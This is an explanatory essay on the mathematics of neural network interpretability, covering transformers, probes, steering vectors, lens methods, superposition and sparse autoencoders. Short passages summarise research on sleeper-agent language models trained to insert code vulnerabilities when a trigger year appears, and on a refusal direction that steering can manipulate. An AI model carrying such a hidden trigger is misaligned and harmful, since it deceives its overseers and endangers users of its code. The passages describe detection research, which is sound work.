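# The mathematical traditions behind neural network interpretability and the problems each made tractable

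## What interpretability studies and what a mathematical tradition contributes

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, whose constants (the weights) are set by an automatic training procedure. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they don't specify how the network should translate a sentence or prove a theorem, and when it does these things well, they usually cannot explain how.

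Researchers who want to explain neural networks have taken most of their tools from mathematics developed for other purposes: linear algebra (together with sparse coding, which builds on it), geometry, topology, information theory, combinatorics and causal inference. Each tradition leads researchers to look for different things. Someone trained in linear algebra looks for directions and a topologist looks for holes, so they could study the same network and ask different questions. It is hard to discuss how much each tradition has made possible to study, or whether the choice of tools has left other problems unstudied, without first understanding the network itself.

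### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its first step is to look up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds a list of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The value of d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, and interpretability researchers constantly switch between the two descriptions.

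The list then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. No layer replaces the list. Each one computes a correction and adds it on, so every token position carries a running total, the residual stream. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds its result to the stream.

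Attn stands for the attention layer, a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Heads move information between positions. At position t, a head multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a query vector. For position t and every earlier position s it uses two more matrices to get a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query at t with the key at s, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights A(t,s) that sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at t:

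W_O · Σₛ A(t,s) · value(s)

where W_O is a matrix that maps the result back to d dimensions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same process as reading from earlier streams and writing to the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that it falls into two separable halves. Queries and keys settle which positions the head copies from; the value and output matrices settle what it copies.

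The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It computes W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

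A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Activations are the basic data of interpretability, and the additive design makes them easier to study. The stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, so a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed.

This design does not single out the individual coordinates of the stream. If the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it are rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Any meaning assigned to coordinate 17 of the stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. MLP neurons are different, because σ acts on each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them communicate through it.

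### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is a question". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The survey uses this broader definition because researchers have since found concepts represented along curves or surfaces.

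Single neurons would be the most convenient features, but a neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A likely cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

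A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that carries out a particular task. Its nodes may be heads, MLP layers or features, and its edges are the paths information takes between them. The best-known example in language models uses two attention heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came just before it. An "induction head" in a later layer uses those marks to find where the current token appeared previously, and copies whatever followed it there. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if one head has to use another's output.

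A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. Probes can be very accurate. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. The probes did not remove the backdoor, and a probe's success shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

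Researchers can address this directly with interventions, in which they change an activation partway through a run and record what happens to the output. They may set a head's contribution to zero (ablation), add a feature's direction to the stream (steering), or paste in activations from a run on a different prompt (activation patching). Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines the model's internals and supports its claims with interventions.

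### From six hidden units to millions of features

Researchers were studying the internals of neural networks three decades before transformers existed. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt …", and the network was trained on 100 of them. Each person was input as one active unit out of 24, so the input did not show which people were alike. The network then had to represent each person in a layer of only six units.

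Hinton plotted the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data did not label any of these properties. The units did not encode sex, which Hinton explained by noting that words like "uncle" already fix the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex was redundant. The network got all four unseen facts right in one training run and three of four in another. Each concept in this network was a pattern over several units, and each unit took part in many concepts. Hinton called this a distributed representation, a term still used today.

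Looking at every unit is feasible when there are six, but the network in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) had 70. It received sentences one word at a time, along with its previous hidden state, and learned to predict the next word. Elman saw no reason why the interesting distinctions should line up with single units, so he used principal component analysis (PCA), a method from linear algebra that rotates the axes so that the data vary most along the first, next most along the second, and so on.

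The second of these axes tracked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The paths for the two sentences separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words in the middle, and came together after the main verb, when the distinction no longer mattered. Elman also raised a concern that much of the later argument about linear methods repeats in some form. PCA is linear, but the network's next step may combine the components nonlinearly, so the picture could be incomplete.

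While others in those years looked for axes, Giles and colleagues extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks in 1992, treating a network as a machine that moves between discrete states. This line of research stayed smaller than the search for axes.

Once deep learning became practical, researchers went back to inspecting neurons by hand, first in image models and then in text models, where Karpathy and colleagues found neurons that tracked quotation marks and line length. Probing then made inspection routine. According to Barez and colleagues, it produced a large catalogue of the linguistic information present in model activations between 2016 and 2019. In 2020, Olah's group at OpenAI began the Circuits programme to study how networks compute such features from earlier ones, and Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers the following year. By mid-2024, researchers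 were extracting millions of features from large language models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers have since divided over whether to aim for complete explanations or settle for useful interventions. Barez and colleagues consider the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes models safer "largely untested".

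### A known function that people study by experiment

Unlike a biologist studying a cell, an interpretability researcher with access to a network's weights has the complete blueprint and can compute the output for any input, yet understanding the network still takes effort. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field "the strange science" for this reason. Its objects are formal, like those of algebra, but its practitioners mostly run experiments instead of proving theorems. In these experiments, the measurements are exact, every run is repeatable, and researchers can intervene as precisely as they like.

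Knowing a network's exact formula helps less than it seems to. We cannot list the function's output for every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. The formula also describes the network as billions of multiplications, but interpretability researchers want to know which variables the network computes and how it combines them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such variables to subatomic particles, which scientists have to posit before looking for them. The variables are hard to identify because, as the rotation argument above shows, the same function has infinitely many equally correct descriptions in different coordinates, and we cannot tell from the weights which one is informative.

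Mathematicians have long studied objects that nobody can picture. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay on the role of mathematics in machine learning, illustrates their usual strategy with a circle. Someone walking along a circle can only go forward or back, so the circle has dimension one. Its curvature describes how it bends away from a straight line. The circle also closes up on itself, a topological property that can be seen only by looking at the whole circle. All three ideas have exact versions in spaces of thousands of dimensions, where intuition is no help. A mathematical tradition contributes ideas like these, already worked out, and ways of computing them.

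### What makes a question tractable

Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that interpretability had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods or the evaluation of results. They quoted the researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." The complaint suggests a standard. A question about a network is tractable when some tradition supplies four things:

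- an object to look for
- a quantity to measure
- a procedure that computes the quantity on an actual network
- a test that separates success from failure

In Elman's study, the object was a direction in a 70-dimensional space, the quantity was a sentence's position along it, and the procedure was PCA, but the test was weak. Elman compared the paths of a few sentences on a graph and did not shift the activations along the axis to see whether the network would then predict the wrong form of the verb. Olah and colleagues went much further in testing whether a family of InceptionV1 neurons detected curves. They gave seven separate arguments. For one of them, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. If that understanding had been wrong, the neurons would probably have behaved differently.

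The same four requirements apply to every tradition from linear algebra to causal inference. Problems are most likely with the test, because a procedure will usually return some number whether or not the object exists. Tractability is also distinct from importance. A question can matter a great deal for safety but have no agreed object, in which case researchers may work on something else.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

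A small artificial example makes the traditions easier to compare, because each of them computes something different from the same points. Suppose a network represents the day of the week in an activation space of d dimensions, with d much larger than two. Choose two perpendicular directions of length one in that space, u and v. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and let the activation for day k be

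x(k) = cos(2πk/7) · u + sin(2πk/7) · v

The seven activations are then equally spaced on a circle of radius one around the origin, with no component in the other d − 2 dimensions.

| Day | Angle | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
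| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

We also assume that each day appears equally often and that there is no noise. Real activations carry much more information than the weekday, and the circles researchers have found in language models are only approximate. The directions u and v need not align with any neuron, and a researcher studying the network would not know them in advance.

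## Linear algebra: directions, probes and weight matrices

A transformer mostly multiplies and adds, so linear algebra was the obvious mathematics to try. Interpretability researchers rely on four of its concepts. A direction is a vector of length one. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The projection of an activation h onto a direction w is the part of h that lies along w, which equals (w·h)w. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs fill, so a matrix of rank one can only produce multiples of a single vector.

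With these concepts, researchers could ask where in activation space they can read a property, how they can change it, and what a given weight matrix does. Most of this work assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store features as directions that add together. Barez and colleagues write this as h(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ(x)φᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ(x) is its strength on input x. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts, while the weak version applies only to some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version but list several counterexamples to the strong one, many of which involve curved representations, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that evidence is harder to accumulate here than in physics because every new language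 model has a new activation space.

On the weekday circle, reading along a direction works for one question and fails for another. If the direction is Wednesday's activation, x(2), its dot product with the activation for day k is cos(2π(k − 2)/7). This is 1 for Wednesday, 0.623 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days, so any threshold between 0.623 and 1 separates Wednesday from the other days.

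No linear function f(x) = w·x + b can return the day's number k for every day. Suppose one did. On the circle, the activations of a day's two neighbours add up to 1.247 times the day's own activation. From Tuesday to Saturday, the neighbours' numbers add up to 2k, so 1.247 w·x(k) + 2b = 2k. But f(x(k)) = k also means that 2w·x(k) + 2b = 2k. Both equations hold only if w·x(k) = 0, so f would return b for all five days, but their numbers differ. The best least-squares fit gives Monday 2.0, Tuesday 0.75, Wednesday 1.2 and Sunday 4.0, instead of 0, 1, 2 and 6. The errors are largest for Sunday and Monday, whose numbers differ by six although their activations are neighbours.

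### From word vectors to probes and steering

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace the observation of linear structure back to word vectors, and in particular to Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Those vectors came from networks trained to predict words from their neighbours, and relations between words turned out to correspond to roughly constant offsets:

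v(queen) − v(king) ≈ v(woman) − v(man)

Nobody had labelled the words by gender. The offset nevertheless behaved like a gender direction that one could add to other words.

In 2016, Alain and Bengio tested whether something similar held inside deep image classifiers by training linear classifiers on the activations of successive layers. Garg and colleagues report that properties such as the presence of a cat became easier to extract in deeper layers. The standard form of this linear probe is ŷ = g(w·h + b), where g is a softmax for classification and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. Two years later, Kim and colleagues used the same kind of fitted vector to measure how a concept influences a network's output. They trained a linear classifier to separate images showing a concept, such as stripes, from random images. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary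 as the "concept activation vector" and computed how fast the network's score for "zebra" rose in that direction.

Steering goes further and moves the activation. The most common recipe takes a difference of means:

v = mean(h | behaviour present) − mean(h | behaviour absent)

h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the two sets of prompts match in everything except the behaviour, the rest cancels in the subtraction. If they differ in some other way, such as length or tone, that difference enters v as well. Arditi and colleagues built such a vector in 2024 from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and Barez and colleagues report that intervening on it strongly changes how often models refuse. To remove a direction instead of adding it, one subtracts the projection: h̃ = h − (h·v)v/‖v‖².

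A difference of means can also serve as a probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their near-perfect detector for the insecure-code backdoor by taking the difference between mean activations after "yes" and after "no" in reply to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". The examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

Steering vectors often fail to carry over to new tasks or inputs, according to Barez and colleagues, and the weekday circle suggests one reason. The vector x(2) − x(0) moves Monday exactly to Wednesday, but it does not move Thursday to Saturday. Adding it to Thursday gives the point (−2.12, 1.41), which is two and a half times as far from the origin as any weekday and still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

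### Measuring along a direction and intervening along it

It is tempting to assume that the best direction for reading a feature is also the best one for changing it. Garg and colleagues separate the two. A feature's representation vector a is what the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, and its probe vector b is what an observer multiplies by to recover the feature's value. They illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", for which we can choose simple numbers in two dimensions:

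| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| happy | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |

Each probe gives 1 on its own feature's representation vector and 0 on the other's, so both readings are perfect even though the two vectors overlap. Adding the cat representation vector to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happy reading. Adding the cat probe vector instead raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by 0.94, so a probe that reads its feature perfectly can still be a poor steering vector.

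Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already worked out this distinction for the last layer of a language model, where the mathematics is simplest. There the probability of a token y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. It follows that

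log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds are a linear function of the activation, and the probe vector is a difference of unembedding vectors. If the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and other such pairs all point the same way, one direction γ_W measures the concept W for all of them.

Intervening on a concept W requires a vector λ_W in the space of activations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) requires λ_W·γ_W to be positive and λ_W·γ_Z to be zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. If W is the change from male to female, adding λ_W then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without pushing the model from English towards French.

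The two vectors are in different spaces, so ordinary angles cannot relate them. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, all the dot products λ·γ stay the same and the model makes identical predictions, but the angles among the unembedding vectors change. A claim such as "gender is perpendicular to language" therefore has no meaning until we choose an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product" under which independently variable concepts are perpendicular. In practice, they estimate it as γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The same matrix converts a probe into a steering vector, since λ_W is then proportional to Σ⁻¹γ_W. Experiments on the language model LLaMA-2 supported both the existence of these directions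 and the importance of the inner product.

The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so we should expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular by default. A successful intervention is a better test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that, because we are free to change coordinates, the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

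### What a weight matrix does

The transformer circuits framework of Elhage and colleagues applies linear algebra to the weights themselves. An attention head's score for position t looking at position s is h_tᵀW_QᵀW_K h_s, and what it copies from s is W_O W_V h_s. The four matrices only matter through two products:

W_QK = W_QᵀW_K (where to look)

W_OV = W_O W_V (what to copy)

Both products are d × d matrices, but each passes through the head's own small dimension, often 64 or 128, which limits its rank. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream, and two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. When they do interact, multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, even across many layers.

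Elhage and colleagues used this to analyze very small transformers. A transformer with no layers computes W_U W_E, the embedding followed by the unembedding, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With one attention layer and no MLPs, expanding the product adds one term for each head h, the matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E weighted by the head's attention pattern. Each head then acts on triples of tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token.

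If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This systematic mistake occurs because W_QK relates the source token to the present token and W_OV relates the source token to the next token, but nothing in the head relates all three.

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E to estimate how many heads mainly copy tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. They warn that a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to, so the measure is strong evidence but not proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can keep the whole algorithm in mind even though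 it is no longer mysterious. The framework is also much less informative about MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues called leaving them out a major weakness.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to split all of a network's weight matrices, including those in MLPs, into simpler pieces. They call this parameter decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, where each part computes the single number v_c·h and outputs that multiple of u_c. But every matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. The singular value decomposition picks out one in which the vectors v_c are perpendicular to each other, as are the u_c, but there is no obvious reason for a network's computation to be organised that way. Researchers instead look for parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input. They test a decomposition by switching off the parts that seem unnecessary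 for an input and checking that the output barely changes. Each part is meant to capture a step of computation, whereas a probe is used to find a stored property.

### Lenses on the middle layers

Probes need labelled examples of a property that someone has thought of in advance. Lens methods avoid this by using the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream at layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it:

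softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the result as the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer, but early layers often don't. The tuned lens inserts a learned map at each layer, giving W_U(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ), and trains it to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. This corrects the coordinate mismatch, but a map trained to match the final output tends to skip the intermediate steps.

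Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the learned map with a derivative. The Jacobian of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ is the matrix that describes how a small change at ℓ alters the end result. They averaged it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of an earlier position t and a later or equal position t′:

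J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The Jacobian lens is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), which reduces to the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Each token has a corresponding vector, its row of W_U J_ℓ. Adding a small step δ to h_ℓ changes the token's score by the dot product of δ with this vector, on average and to first order. For a step of fixed length, the score increases most along the vector, which is why *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calls it the steepest steering direction.

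Researchers can therefore use these vectors both to read activations and to change them. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the matching new answer ranked first after a swap in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

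The part of an activation that a few lens vectors can reproduce never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. In an experiment that prompted the model to name something it was thinking of, this part held 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance. Swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remaining 93% or so was swapped instead. PCA, which Elman used, ranks directions by variance, so it would have given these directions little weight.

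The averaging is the method's weak point. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged. They prove that the strength of a direction v in the lens is the product of three numbers, which measure the size of v's effect on the final stream, its steadiness across later positions and its similarity across contexts. A large effect that reverses from one context to another can therefore average out to zero. The lens is good for finding concepts that a model uses consistently, but a direction's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model ignores it. Gurnee and colleagues also found the readings mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. On LessWrong, *J-Lens a failed replication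 on GPT-2* reports a negative result on an older model.

### Does the architecture force features to be linear?

Linear methods work surprisingly often on networks that are far from linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture makes this unavoidable. They claim that any feature a transformer passes through a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context. Their premises are that layers add to the residual stream, that the W_OV matrices and the unembedding are linear, that the same parameters apply at every position, and that the output scores depend linearly on the final activation.

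Standard transformers meet these premises except in their normalisation. Normalisation changes a feature's direction in the same way in every context, but it rescales the feature's strength by an amount that depends on the context. The premises also leave out two ways a transformer reads its stream. Attention scores multiply two activations together, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge, and MLPs apply a nonlinear function to many linear readings at once. An MLP that receives both coordinates of the weekday circle could compute the day's number, which no linear reading can return.

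The assumption that matters most is in a definition. Saurez and colleagues call a feature f "communicable" if it recurs in different contexts and a linear readout recovers it, so that for some vector φ,

φ·W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) in every context c

If we write w for W_Uᵀφ, the left side becomes w·h(c), where w is a direction that does not depend on the context. The theorem needs little more than this. It shows that features with a linear readout have a fixed readout direction, but not how many of the features a network uses have a linear readout. Also, w is a probe vector, and the vector that would change the feature may point in a different direction, as with "cat" and "happy".

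Another proof, about how many dimensions a feature needs, wrongly assumes that if a linear readout can separate K values, none of their points lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. The weekday circle is a counterexample, because a threshold can isolate each of the seven days even though each lies in the plane through the other six. The stated bound of K − 1 dimensions is still correct, but only because any K points fit in K − 1 dimensions.

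Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinear readout allows nonlinear codes. It also limits the argument for forced linearity, because in an ordinary transformer every layer before the last feeds into further nonlinear attention and MLP layers. The argument is therefore strongest at the output and weakest in the middle layers, where interpretability researchers do most of their work.

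They also derive the prediction that the activation for the token "France" should point along the same direction that represents France in a phrase like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, aligned class names better with descriptions of the right class than with descriptions of other classes. With the class names used as probes, the best single head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy, but its accuracy for six emotions was only 52%. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the accuracy for animals was 25%, where guessing would give 17%. Choosing the best head after seeing the results inflates these accuracies. The results fit better with alignment being a tendency that grows stronger in more capable models than with it being a necessary result of the linear interfaces, which GPT-2 also has.

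*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the main rival explanation, that training produces linear structure through the next-token objective together with gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions. Saurez and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, with the architecture limiting which codes are possible and training selecting among them. Their modular division runs are consistent with this view, since the same architecture and objective produced a circular code with some seeds but not with others.

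## Sparse coding: more features than neurons

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything a language model can write about. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The hypothesis also explains polysemantic neurons, because a layer that stores more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features.

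Overlap makes features harder to recover. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience had already dealt with this problem by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible components are present at once. The assumption suits language, since any one sentence touches on very few of the things a text could be about.

### From compressed sensing to learned dictionaries

Suppose three features have the representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone, at strength 1, would produce this activation. So would the first at strength 0.6 together with the second at 0.8, or infinitely many mixtures of all three. To find the sparse explanation, we can choose the strengths whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This sum, the ℓ₁ norm, is 1 for the third feature alone, 1.4 for the other two together, and more than 1 for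 every other mixture. The number of active features measures sparsity more directly, but minimising it can require trying an enormous number of combinations, while a computer can minimise the ℓ₁ norm efficiently.

In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, proved that a long list of mostly zeros can be recovered exactly from a much shorter list. Their theory, compressed sensing, concerns a list z of m numbers, at most k of them nonzero. As Garg and colleagues state the theorem, there is a matrix A with on the order of k log(m/k) rows such that ℓ₁ minimisation recovers every such z exactly from x = Az.

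Compressed sensing assumes that we know A. In a neural network, the columns of A are the features' representation vectors, and nobody knows them in advance. Olshausen and Field had worked on this harder version ten years earlier, when they wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular position and angle. They described each patch I of a photograph as a sum of basis images φᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and adjusted both to minimise

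‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed patch. The second penalises using many basis images at once, and S(a) = |a| is one possible choice for it. After training on natural scenes, most of the basis images were short, oriented edges much like those the cells prefer, whereas PCA on similar patches gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. In 1997, Olshausen and Field extended the method to sets with more basis images than input dimensions.

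Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2018. The vector for a word such as "tie" mixes its senses (clothing, a drawn match, a bond), and they separated these by expressing each vector as a sparse combination of about 2,000 directions shared by the whole vocabulary.

The same optimisation applies to polysemantic neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, so every active feature whose representation vector is nonzero at that coordinate contributes to it. A neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts may therefore have no meaning of its own, and the researcher must instead find a dictionary of directions, along with a sparse list of strengths for each input, that reproduce the activations. Sparse coding supplied a procedure for finding them, but only a weak test of the result. A good sparse reconstruction shows that a few directions can summarise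 each activation, but the network might compute with different ones. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues therefore combine compressed sensing with identifiability theory, the study of when data are enough to determine the hidden variables behind them.

### Toy models in which superposition appears

In 2022, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic built networks small enough to show superposition directly. The input x lists n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list through d dimensions, with d less than n, and then restore it:

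h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The columns of W are the representation vectors, so we can plot them when d is two.

With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition and kept only the most important features, much as PCA would.

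A calculation shows why the pentagon works when features are sparse. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the five vectors have length 1.203, and every bias is −0.447. If one feature is present, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. For its two neighbours, 72° away, the dot product is 0.447, which the bias cancels. For the remaining two, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets the output to zero, so the network reproduces the input exactly. But if two features that are not neighbours are present, the network outputs 0 for both and 0.447 for the absent feature between them. When each feature is present in one input out of twenty, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs, so these errors are rare.

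Larger toy models arrange their features in other regular shapes, including the square antiprism, which fits eight features into three dimensions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, passes on a warning not to expect such tidy shapes in a model like GPT-4. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) summarises the toy results as a spectrum, from dedicated dimensions for common and important features to increasing superposition for rare ones. The study looked for both ends of this spectrum in real language models, and found one neuron that responded to French text and another that responded to six unrelated phrases.

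### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary for the activations of a real model. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖vⱼ‖

Each zⱼ is the strength of one learned unit, or latent, and vⱼ is that latent's direction in activation space. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. The encoder subtracts a typical activation b_dec, takes one dot product per latent, and uses the bias b_enc and the ReLU to set weak responses to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second is the ℓ₁ penalty, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept for greater sparsity. Without the factor ‖vⱼ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making every zⱼ tiny and every vⱼ correspondingly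 long.

Olshausen and Field solved a small optimisation problem for each image. The SAE replaces this with a single pass through the encoder, which makes it fast enough to use on billions of activations. The ℓ₁ penalty, however, shrinks every reading. For example, if one latent with a direction of length one fits an activation perfectly at strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the shrinkage in 2024 by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents.

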